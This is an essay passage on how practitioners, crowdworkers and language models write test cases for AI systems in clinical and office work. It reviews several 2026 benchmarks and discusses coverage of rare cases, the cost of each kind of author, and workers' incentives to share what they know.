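Models are most useful where people have already written down the right answer. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) describes how Gemini 3 Flash turned published clinical guidance into 32,653 scenarios. Nurses would need years to write that many. For each piece of guidance, the model wrote two to four patients, some with typical symptoms and some with subtle or confusing ones. Comparing 82 pairs of American and international editions also produced 731 scenarios in which the right answer depends on the place.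 But each answer comes from the guidance, so the method can't cover signs that only nurses know about. In the early 1990s, it would have missed the signs of sepsis that neonatal nurses recognized but that weren't in the literature.

Practitioners are hard to replace when nobody has written the case down, but their time is expensive. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) warns that experts can become a bottleneck, and recommends getting several test cases and reference answers from each review session. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026), clinicians designed 128 cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote them out in full, which saved the experts a lot of writing. Experts then reviewed the results, approving 89 in the first round, sending 38 back for revision, and ultimately rejecting one. The high approval rate shows that the model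 could carry out the clinicians' designs, but not that the designs covered the full range of cases psychiatrists see.

It also matters who thinks of the scenarios. For the telephone advice system in *ALLMTS* (2026), a model drafted them, one nurse editor corrected each draft and another reviewed it independently. Each scenario tests one question from an existing guideline. A nurse who edits such a draft will catch a wrong symptom, but has no particular reason to mention a caller whose problem fits none of the guidelines. The scenarios also leave out people's occupations, which makes them more uniform, but a nurse might want to know that a caller with painful eyes spent the afternoon welding. A tester could ask the nurses for unusual calls before showing them any drafts, then have the model write variants of those calls.

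### Comparing authors at equal cost

None of these studies gave crowdworkers, testing specialists, practitioners and models the same budget and measured how much of a real job their test cases covered. An accounts office with fifty clerks could host such an experiment. Suppose each team of authors gets $2,000, at the following made-up rates:

| Authors | Rate | What each team gets |
|---|---|---|
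| Crowdworkers | $20 an hour | 50 people for two hours each |
| Invoice clerks from other offices | $50 an hour | 10 people for four hours each |
| Testing specialists | $100 an hour | 4 people for five hours each |
| A current language model | $500 for computing, $50 an hour for a clerk | 30 hours of checking, enough for about 600 drafts at three minutes each |

Every team would receive the office's written procedure and the same instructions to describe unusual invoices and how the office should handle them. Because some teams will be better than others, the experiment needs several of each kind, and six of each would cost $48,000. The office's own clerks could form a fifth kind of team, since they know about the elevator firm, while outsiders know only that such suppliers exist.

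The office should collect the invoices for comparison after all the teams have finished, so that no team could have seen them. Its clerks would set aside every unusual invoice that arrived on 20 randomly chosen working days. That gives about 400 invoices if the office receives 250,000 a year and 2% are unusual. Two other clerks, who don't know which team wrote which suite, would first agree on how finely to divide the kinds of invoice, then decide whether each invoice belongs to a kind in the suite.

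If one suite covers 70% of these invoices and another covers 60%, a sample of 400 invoices would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 17 points for the difference. A sample of 40 would be too small to show which suite was better. These intervals account only for chance in which invoices arrived, not for variation between teams of the same kind, so the researchers would also have to compare those teams with one another.

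Having clerks pick out the unusual invoices favors the teams of clerks, because both groups may overlook the same things. To check for this, someone from outside the office should review a random sample of the invoices the clerks didn't set aside. The researchers should also count the test cases that have a wrong answer or describe something that never happens, since a team could raise its coverage by listing every mishap it can imagine. They can measure difficulty by running an AI system on the suites, but should report it separately from coverage.

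The most useful comparison for the manager may be between two teams of clerks and a mixed pair of one clerk team and one model team, which costs the same. If the mixed pair covers more of the 400 invoices, the manager should spend some of the money on the model, even if a single team of clerks does better than a single model team.

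## Suites written by practitioners in medicine and office work

Before adopting a test suite that practitioners helped write, a hospital or accounts office should ask who wrote the cases, what experience the writers drew on, why the team kept those cases, and whether anyone looked for rare ones.

### Uncommon X-rays from one site

In 2022, Sanayei, Abdalla and colleagues, in *The Challenge Dataset*, described a small suite that an imaging provider can build before it lets an AI system read its X-rays. They did look for rare cases. Their method has five steps:

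1. Decide what job the system will do.
2. Choose the edge cases, which are findings that are uncommon, risky to miss or clinically important.
3. Work out how many images the suite needs.
4. Compile the images by hand.
5. Run the system on them and examine the results.

A set of 410 chest X-rays was compiled and used to test four classifiers, programs that label an image with the problems it shows. One came from an outside developer, and the other three were trained on open datasets. Sensitivity (the share of real problems a classifier catches) was 20.7% lower than the developers had reported, and specificity (the share of problem-free images it correctly clears) was 10.5% lower.

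The shortfall was apparently larger for edge cases, at 43.4% for critical findings and 45.9% for unusual ones. The second figure's interval runs from 23% to 69%, so the suite can't have held many unusual images. Experts who reviewed the results found mistakes that could have harmed patients, including a missed pneumomediastinum (air that has leaked into the middle of the chest).

The gaps probably arise both because a site's patients and machines differ from the developer's and because Sanayei and colleagues filled the suite with difficult images. Separately scoring a few hundred randomly chosen X-rays from the same site would show how much each cause contributes.

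The site handles about 40,000 images a year, and Sanayei and colleagues put the minimum size of the suite at about 400, or 1%. That is encouragingly little work, but the percentage isn't a guide for other sites. The precision of a result depends on how many images of a finding the suite contains, not on how many images the site handles, so 40 would be too few for a clinic with 4,000 X-rays a year.

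### Four clinical suites from 2026

More recent teams have given clinicians different jobs. In *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models on Expert-Authored Clinical Reasoning* (Ismail, Chen and Merali, 2026), practising clinicians wrote five scenarios, each in the writer's own specialty. For *KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), 35 clinicians from Canada and China built 333 simulated consultations. In *ALLMTS*, nurse editors revised a model's drafts into 566 scenarios for a telephone advice system. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinical questions.

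| Suite | Where a case starts | Who shapes it | Why it stays in the suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ismail and colleagues | The kind of patient the author treats | One clinician, with another reviewing the rubric | Three AI models average below 60% on it |
| Fang and colleagues | A disease | Clinicians, with a model helping to write it up | Clinicians approve it after trial runs |
| *ALLMTS* | One question in a guideline | A model, then two nurse editors | The editors agree on it, and five triage nurses validate it |
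| Feng and colleagues | A doctor's question | A model, which rewords it to protect privacy | At least one doctor rates a pair of answers to it |

None of these teams selected cases for being rare. Ismail and colleagues chose cases for their difficulty, which partly explains the low scores on their suite. The best of the three models, Claude Opus 4.7, earned 47% of the available points.

The pattern of mistakes is more informative than the total score. The clinicians gave each criterion a weight from 1 (trivial) to 5 (critical). The models met 80% to 90% of the trivial criteria but only 32% to 42% of the critical ones, and all the models missed the same 55 of the 108 critical criteria. But 33 of those 55 come from one scenario, about a woman with twins, severe asthma and pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition that raises blood pressure. Without that scenario, the share of critical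 criteria that every model missed falls from 51% to 31% (22 of 70). Since every model missed 33 of the scenario's 38 critical criteria, a tester should ask several other obstetricians whether the ideal answer sets too high a standard.

In KlinikeBench, a model plays the patient, and the AI system under test has to ask questions, order tests and record a diagnosis. The system passes only if it gets the diagnosis right, takes every required action within the case's constraints, and asks about every topic on the author's list. Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass rate, 29.4%, although it got the diagnosis right 90.7% of the time. GPT-6 Astra's pass rate was 24.3%.

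Much of that gap comes from required actions, such as ordering a particular test. Claude Opus 5 took all of them in only 44% of cases. That may be a real weakness, but a typical case requires five actions, and a competent doctor who skipped one would fail too. The 32-step limit also matters a little. Without it, GPT-6 Astra's pass rate on a subset of 50 cases rose from 28% to 36%. Giving the cases to clinicians who didn't write them would show how strict the scoring is.

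The ALLMTS scenarios have 14 possible right answers, from calling an ambulance to care at home. Six are rare, with at most seven scenarios each, and two of those have only one. Together the six account for at most 30 of the 566 scenarios, so a system could get all of them wrong and still score about 95%, which is what ALLMTS scored. The researchers also weight their second main measure by how common each answer is, to keep rare answers from dominating it. That makes sense for measuring average performance, but testing the rare answers requires a separate score and more than one scenario for each.

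Feng and colleagues sampled 100 questions from each of 36 specialties, giving small specialties the same weight as large ones. Doctors' ratings then determined which 620 questions went into the suite. The team had excluded follow-up questions and any that might contain protected patient information, and had used a model to reword the rest. Each step was reasonable, but together they probably removed some of the most awkward cases.

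Doctors also tend to ask a question only when they are in doubt. An experienced doctor who handles a rare kind of case routinely has no reason to ask about it, but a beginner might, so the full log is still a good place to look. It held more than seven million questions from one week, so a kind of question that occurs once in 20,000 would appear there about 350 times. A random sample of 620 would have only a 3% chance of including one.

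The source of the questions may also affect which system rates highest. The doctors in this study preferred OpenEvidence's answers to those of three general-purpose models, but Feng and colleagues cite a study in which general-purpose tools did better on questions from an organization's ChatGPT account. The two studies also differed in their graders and scoring. OpenEvidence ran the survey for the first study, emailing 12,000 doctors, of whom 149 completed the evaluation.

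Because so few doctors are willing to grade answers, teams are tempted to use models, which can favor their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models each ranked eight answers, one of them its own, to each of 620 questions. All eight favored their own answers, placing them 1.22 positions higher on average than the other models did. Using models to grade narrow yes-or-no criteria seems safer. In Ismail's study, model graders agreed with the clinicians on 93% to 95% of such criteria, though the clinicians reconsidered a mark whenever at least two of the three model graders disagreed with it, which may have raised the agreement.

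### Starting from an answer or from an event

A clinician who writes a case for KlinikeBench picks a disease, then chooses some of its symptoms from databases that link diseases to symptoms. The clinician adds the patient's background, the details the patient will reveal only if asked, and the criteria for passing. After watching a trial consultation, the clinician corrects whatever went wrong.

This lets the suite cover 304 different diagnoses, 278 of which appear in only one case. Thirty-five clinicians would have trouble matching that breadth from memory, and the databases let them write about diseases they have never treated.

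An author who starts from the answer tends to choose details that point toward it. If the answer is poisoning by digoxin, a heart drug, the author might give the patient typical signs such as nausea, confusion and a slow pulse. In the digoxin scenario from Ismail's study, the records are misleading at first. The hospital had admitted the patient for heart failure, but a blood marker of heart strain had since fallen from 1,240 to 680, evidence that fluid overload was no longer the problem. All three models kept the admission diagnosis. Practitioners remember cases like this because the chart misled someone, which a database of symptoms doesn't record.

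A rare disease is also different from a rare case that workers handle routinely. Two patients on a ward can share a surname whatever diseases they have, so an author who starts from a diagnosis would not arrive at that case. Each KlinikeBench case has a target disease, which leaves little room for patients who turn out to have nothing wrong with them. The neonatal nurses Militello interviewed gave such cases when they described hunches that had proved wrong.

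Starting from a guideline similarly limits the author, so the 95% result on the ALLMTS scenarios shows only that the system follows its guideline.

A tester could combine these approaches by using the list of diseases to prompt a clinician's memory. The tester names a disease and asks when the clinician last saw it, what was misleading about the case, and which patient looked the same but was fine. This covers a broad range of diseases and adds details that the list lacks.

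### Finished projects from office professionals

In GDPval, which OpenAI published in fall 2025, industry experts supplied tasks from 44 occupations. Each task asks for a finished piece of work, such as a document or spreadsheet, and other experts compare the AI's version with one by a human professional. OpenAI released five tasks per occupation. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) reports that graders initially judged 47.6% of the best model's work to be at least as good as the professional's. *JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that scores had passed 70 by May 2026.

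Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) introduced Agents' Last Exam in June 2026, with the help of more than 250 industry experts. Committees of practitioners first map the work in each field. Experts then upload projects they have already completed, which typically took them days or weeks. They use AI tools to help specify the instructions, input files, software, expected result and scoring method. Reviewers accept each proposal or send it back for revision. Engineers turn accepted proposals into working tests, and a committee of experts checks the final versions.

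This produced 1,490 task instances, although 323 were still awaiting the final check. Of the total, 960 came from outside submissions, and the team commissioned the other 530. The best system in the published results, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, fully passed 24.0% of the public tasks, and Claude Code with Claude Fable 5 passed 22.0%. No system passed more than one of the 38 hardest tasks. GPT-6 Astra and other newer models have come out since, so these scores are probably out of date.

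Sun and colleagues also used a language model to help match the content of 16 major earlier benchmarks to their list of 55 subdomains of office and other digital work. GDPval covered 16 subdomains, and all the benchmarks together missed 13.

This finding usefully shows where testers haven't looked. But Agents' Last Exam covers all 55 subdomains partly because its team drew up the list and then collected tasks to fill it, and one ordinary project is enough for a subdomain to count as covered.

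### Why typical tasks leave out exceptions

A team that wants to represent an occupation will usually ask for typical work. If 2% of an office's invoices are unusual and the team picks five at random, it has about a 10% chance of including any unusual ones. If it asks an expert for a good example of the job, the chance is probably lower, since most people would choose one that shows how the work normally goes.

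Requiring tasks to be large can also exclude exceptions. Sun and colleagues want projects that take an expert substantial time, and reject single actions such as applying a color filter to a video. This is sensible for a test of long projects, but it would exclude the elevator firm's invoice, which took the clerk three minutes, and the nurse's one phone call about Mrs. Morgan. Either case would qualify only if the task's author hid it inside a larger project, such as closing the month's accounts.

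Hua and colleagues propose that benchmark authors report four things: the activity they want to represent, the conditions of the test, the product the work requires, and the part of that product the score checks. If the scoring ignores something that the instructions or the benchmark's own claims require, they call this an evaluation gap, which should be fixed. If only the wider job requires it, they call it a scope boundary, and the score is still valid, but nobody should use it to make claims about the wider job.

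The same distinction applies to exceptions. A suite of typical invoices can support a claim about typical invoices, and it is not flawed for leaving out the merged firm. But the manager would be wrong to hand over every invoice to the AI system because of a high score.

Sometimes a task's instructions contain an exception that the scoring rubric omits. One GDPval task calls for a tool to assess the risk of giving a grant to an applicant. Its instructions require yes-or-no questions, except on conflicts of interest. Hua and colleagues found that the public rubric requires a yes-or-no question on every topic, with no exception. A grader who applied the rubric literally could penalize an answer for following the instructions.

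They also examined the tests for 25 public tasks in APEX-SWE, a software benchmark. In 13 of them, a program could get some of the data wrong and still pass. In one task, a program that is supposed to archive customer support tickets can ignore the ticket system, upload an empty list and pass all 14 tests. An office could make the same mistake by checking that an AI system's payment report has the right columns, but not whether the odd invoices in it are right.

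Hua and colleagues' own list of work activities shows how easily some jobs get left out. They began with 18,796 task descriptions from O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations, and kept only those for occupations that need at least medium preparation, which removed about a third. They then removed another 147 mainly about physical labor, performance or routine clerical work. These choices suit a study of knowledge work, but a tester who uses the list for an accounts office should check which tasks are missing.

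### Clerks, nurses and drivers as authors

Most of the people who wrote these suites are doctors or other highly qualified professionals. In ALLMTS, nurses working as editors could rewrite or discard any scenario, but a model wrote the first drafts. Agents' Last Exam excludes sectors whose main work isn't digital, which presumably rules out driving a bus and most bedside nursing. In the driving projects, truck drivers helped set the pass marks for a docking system, but nobody seems to have asked bus drivers to write a suite.

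JobBench probably comes closest to giving ordinary office workers a say. Li and colleagues started from a survey in which more than 1,500 workers rated how much they would like AI to take over each of their duties. They chose 35 occupations, including administrative ones, and built 130 tasks around duties that workers wanted to hand over. They recruited experts through Prolific, a service for finding research participants, and Upwork, a freelance marketplace. The highest published score was 45.9%, achieved by Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7.

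Asking workers what they want to delegate is a good way to choose which tools to build, but a test suite based on their answers can have gaps. A nurse may gladly hand over paperwork but want to keep deciding when to call a doctor. If the hospital later gives that decision to an AI system anyway, a suite of paperwork tasks won't test how well the system makes it.

Li and colleagues also ran several AI systems on each draft task and kept the task only if the systems together met more than 90% of the rubric. This removes broken tasks, but it could also remove a sound task that depends on something only workers know, because none of the systems would get it right. Ismail and colleagues did nearly the opposite, keeping only scenarios that models found difficult. Neither filter measures how often a case occurs or whether workers know how to handle it.

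No one has directly compared clerks, nurses or drivers with senior professionals as test writers. The limited evidence on nurses is encouraging: a panel of five triage nurses gave the correct answer 94.4% of the time on 50 of the ALLMTS scenarios, which suggests that nurses can judge such cases. Writing a case takes other skills, such as specifying files and scoring rules, but engineers helped the experts behind Agents' Last Exam with that and could help clerks too.

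The best person to write a test case is someone who does the work it covers. A doctor can write a good case about choosing a blood thinner but may never have given out the evening doses. If testers recruit only senior people, the suite will miss many of the problems that clerks and nurses resolve before they reach anyone senior.

### Twelve weeks with a chatbot team

Practitioners also need a reason to take part. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) is based on the 12 weeks a researcher spent in 2025 with a university team that was building a chatbot to advise instructors on teaching. The experts were consultants at the university's teaching center, whose job is to give such advice.

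The developers first hoped to record real consultations, but gave up because recording would have changed the conversations and might have damaged the instructors' trust in the center. Four staged conversations produced too little material, so the developers built a chatbot that played an instructor with a problem. Eighteen experts, paid by the hour, typed their advice to it, which produced more than 130 conversations.

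The experts helped for several reasons, including curiosity about AI, the pay and the chance to influence a tool their colleagues would use. Their trust in the university mattered a great deal, and they said they would have been less comfortable contributing to a commercial product. One expert was glad to take part because they were skeptical of AI.

One expert found the work tiring and could manage only two or three conversations at a time because the problems kept repeating. To stay engaged, the expert looked for more interesting ones. Experts who choose their own topics will therefore probably skip the undramatic cases that a tester may want. The same expert suggested speaking instead of typing, which is how most clerks and nurses would tell a story.

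The developers also held three workshops, each with two experts, to write scoring criteria for a model that would judge the chatbot. Several experts had trouble remembering that they were there to improve the criteria, not the chatbot. They wanted to see the criteria beforehand and to watch the scores change as they edited the wording. Rating whole conversations later proved too tedious for the experts, so the developers, who didn't give such advice for a living, did it themselves.

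Some experts worried about where their knowledge would end up. One joked about the developers trying to take the job and said, "I'm giving it all my tips and tricks". Yet most were confident that a chatbot couldn't fully replace them, because instructors bring them problems that call for confidentiality and judgment. The interviews covered one team at one university, and everyone interviewed had agreed to take part. An invoice clerk who expects the software to do the whole job may be much less willing to talk.

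### Pay, credit and reasons to keep quiet

Knowing how to handle odd cases helps make an experienced worker hard to replace. Suppose a tester pays a clerk $50 an hour for four hours, or $200, to share such cases, and losing the job would cost the clerk $22,500 in wages. If sharing them raises the chance of losing the job by just one percentage point, the expected loss is $225, so the clerk would be better off financially withholding them.

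Workers have the strongest incentive to stay silent about a case when few others know about it, which is also when the tester most needs them to report it. If only two clerks look after the awkward suppliers, their silence could keep those cases out of the suite, whereas one clerk's silence makes little difference when fifty know about a case, because somebody else will mention it.

Workers' cases can help improve AI systems even if the workers are promised that the cases are "only for testing." Fang and colleagues used 283 of their 333 cases to train a small model, which raised its pass rate on the other 50 from 0% to 8%. At the university, the developers wanted the experts' conversations for both training and evaluation, and later generated 1,000 artificial conversations modeled on them. A suite that nobody trains on still gives developers a target. Sun and colleagues argue that AI tends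 to improve faster in a field once the field has a widely used benchmark, and that systems able to pass theirs would be ready for industrial use.

A good suite can also protect workers, though. If the clerks' cases show that an assistant gets 40% of unusual invoices wrong, the office has a reason to keep clerks on that work. Without those cases, the manager may discover the errors only after letting the clerks go, and the remaining staff will have to correct them.

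Employers have a reasonable case for asking workers to share what they know. The clerks learned about the elevator firm's invoices during paid hours, and that information is the company's business. If the two clerks who know the awkward suppliers retire, the office has a problem with or without AI. On a ward, patients would be harmed if a nurse stayed silent and an AI assistant withheld the wrong Mrs. Morgan's blood thinner, so a hospital can fairly expect its nurses to point out such dangers.

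But workers may not remember the information or speak frankly even if the employer has a right to it, so the employer still has to offer decent terms, which it can usually afford. At the made-up error costs used earlier, an office that handles 250,000 invoices a year would save about $50,000 a year by choosing the better of two AI assistants, while paying all fifty clerks for four hours each would cost $10,000.

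Szymanski and colleagues recommend telling experts exactly how a team will use their contributions, and limiting that use in an agreement similar to a license. An office could promise, for example, to use the cases only for testing and not to pass them to the software's developer. They also suggest offering experts authorship, acknowledgment or a share of the rights to the results. Sun and colleagues list their data contributors by name, which can help a researcher's career. A clerk would probably get more from a bonus or a promise about jobs, if the employer has a record of keeping its promises.

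The tester should let workers choose for each case whether to attach their names. A nurse may want recognition for describing a clever check, but needs anonymity when describing how they broke a hospital rule.
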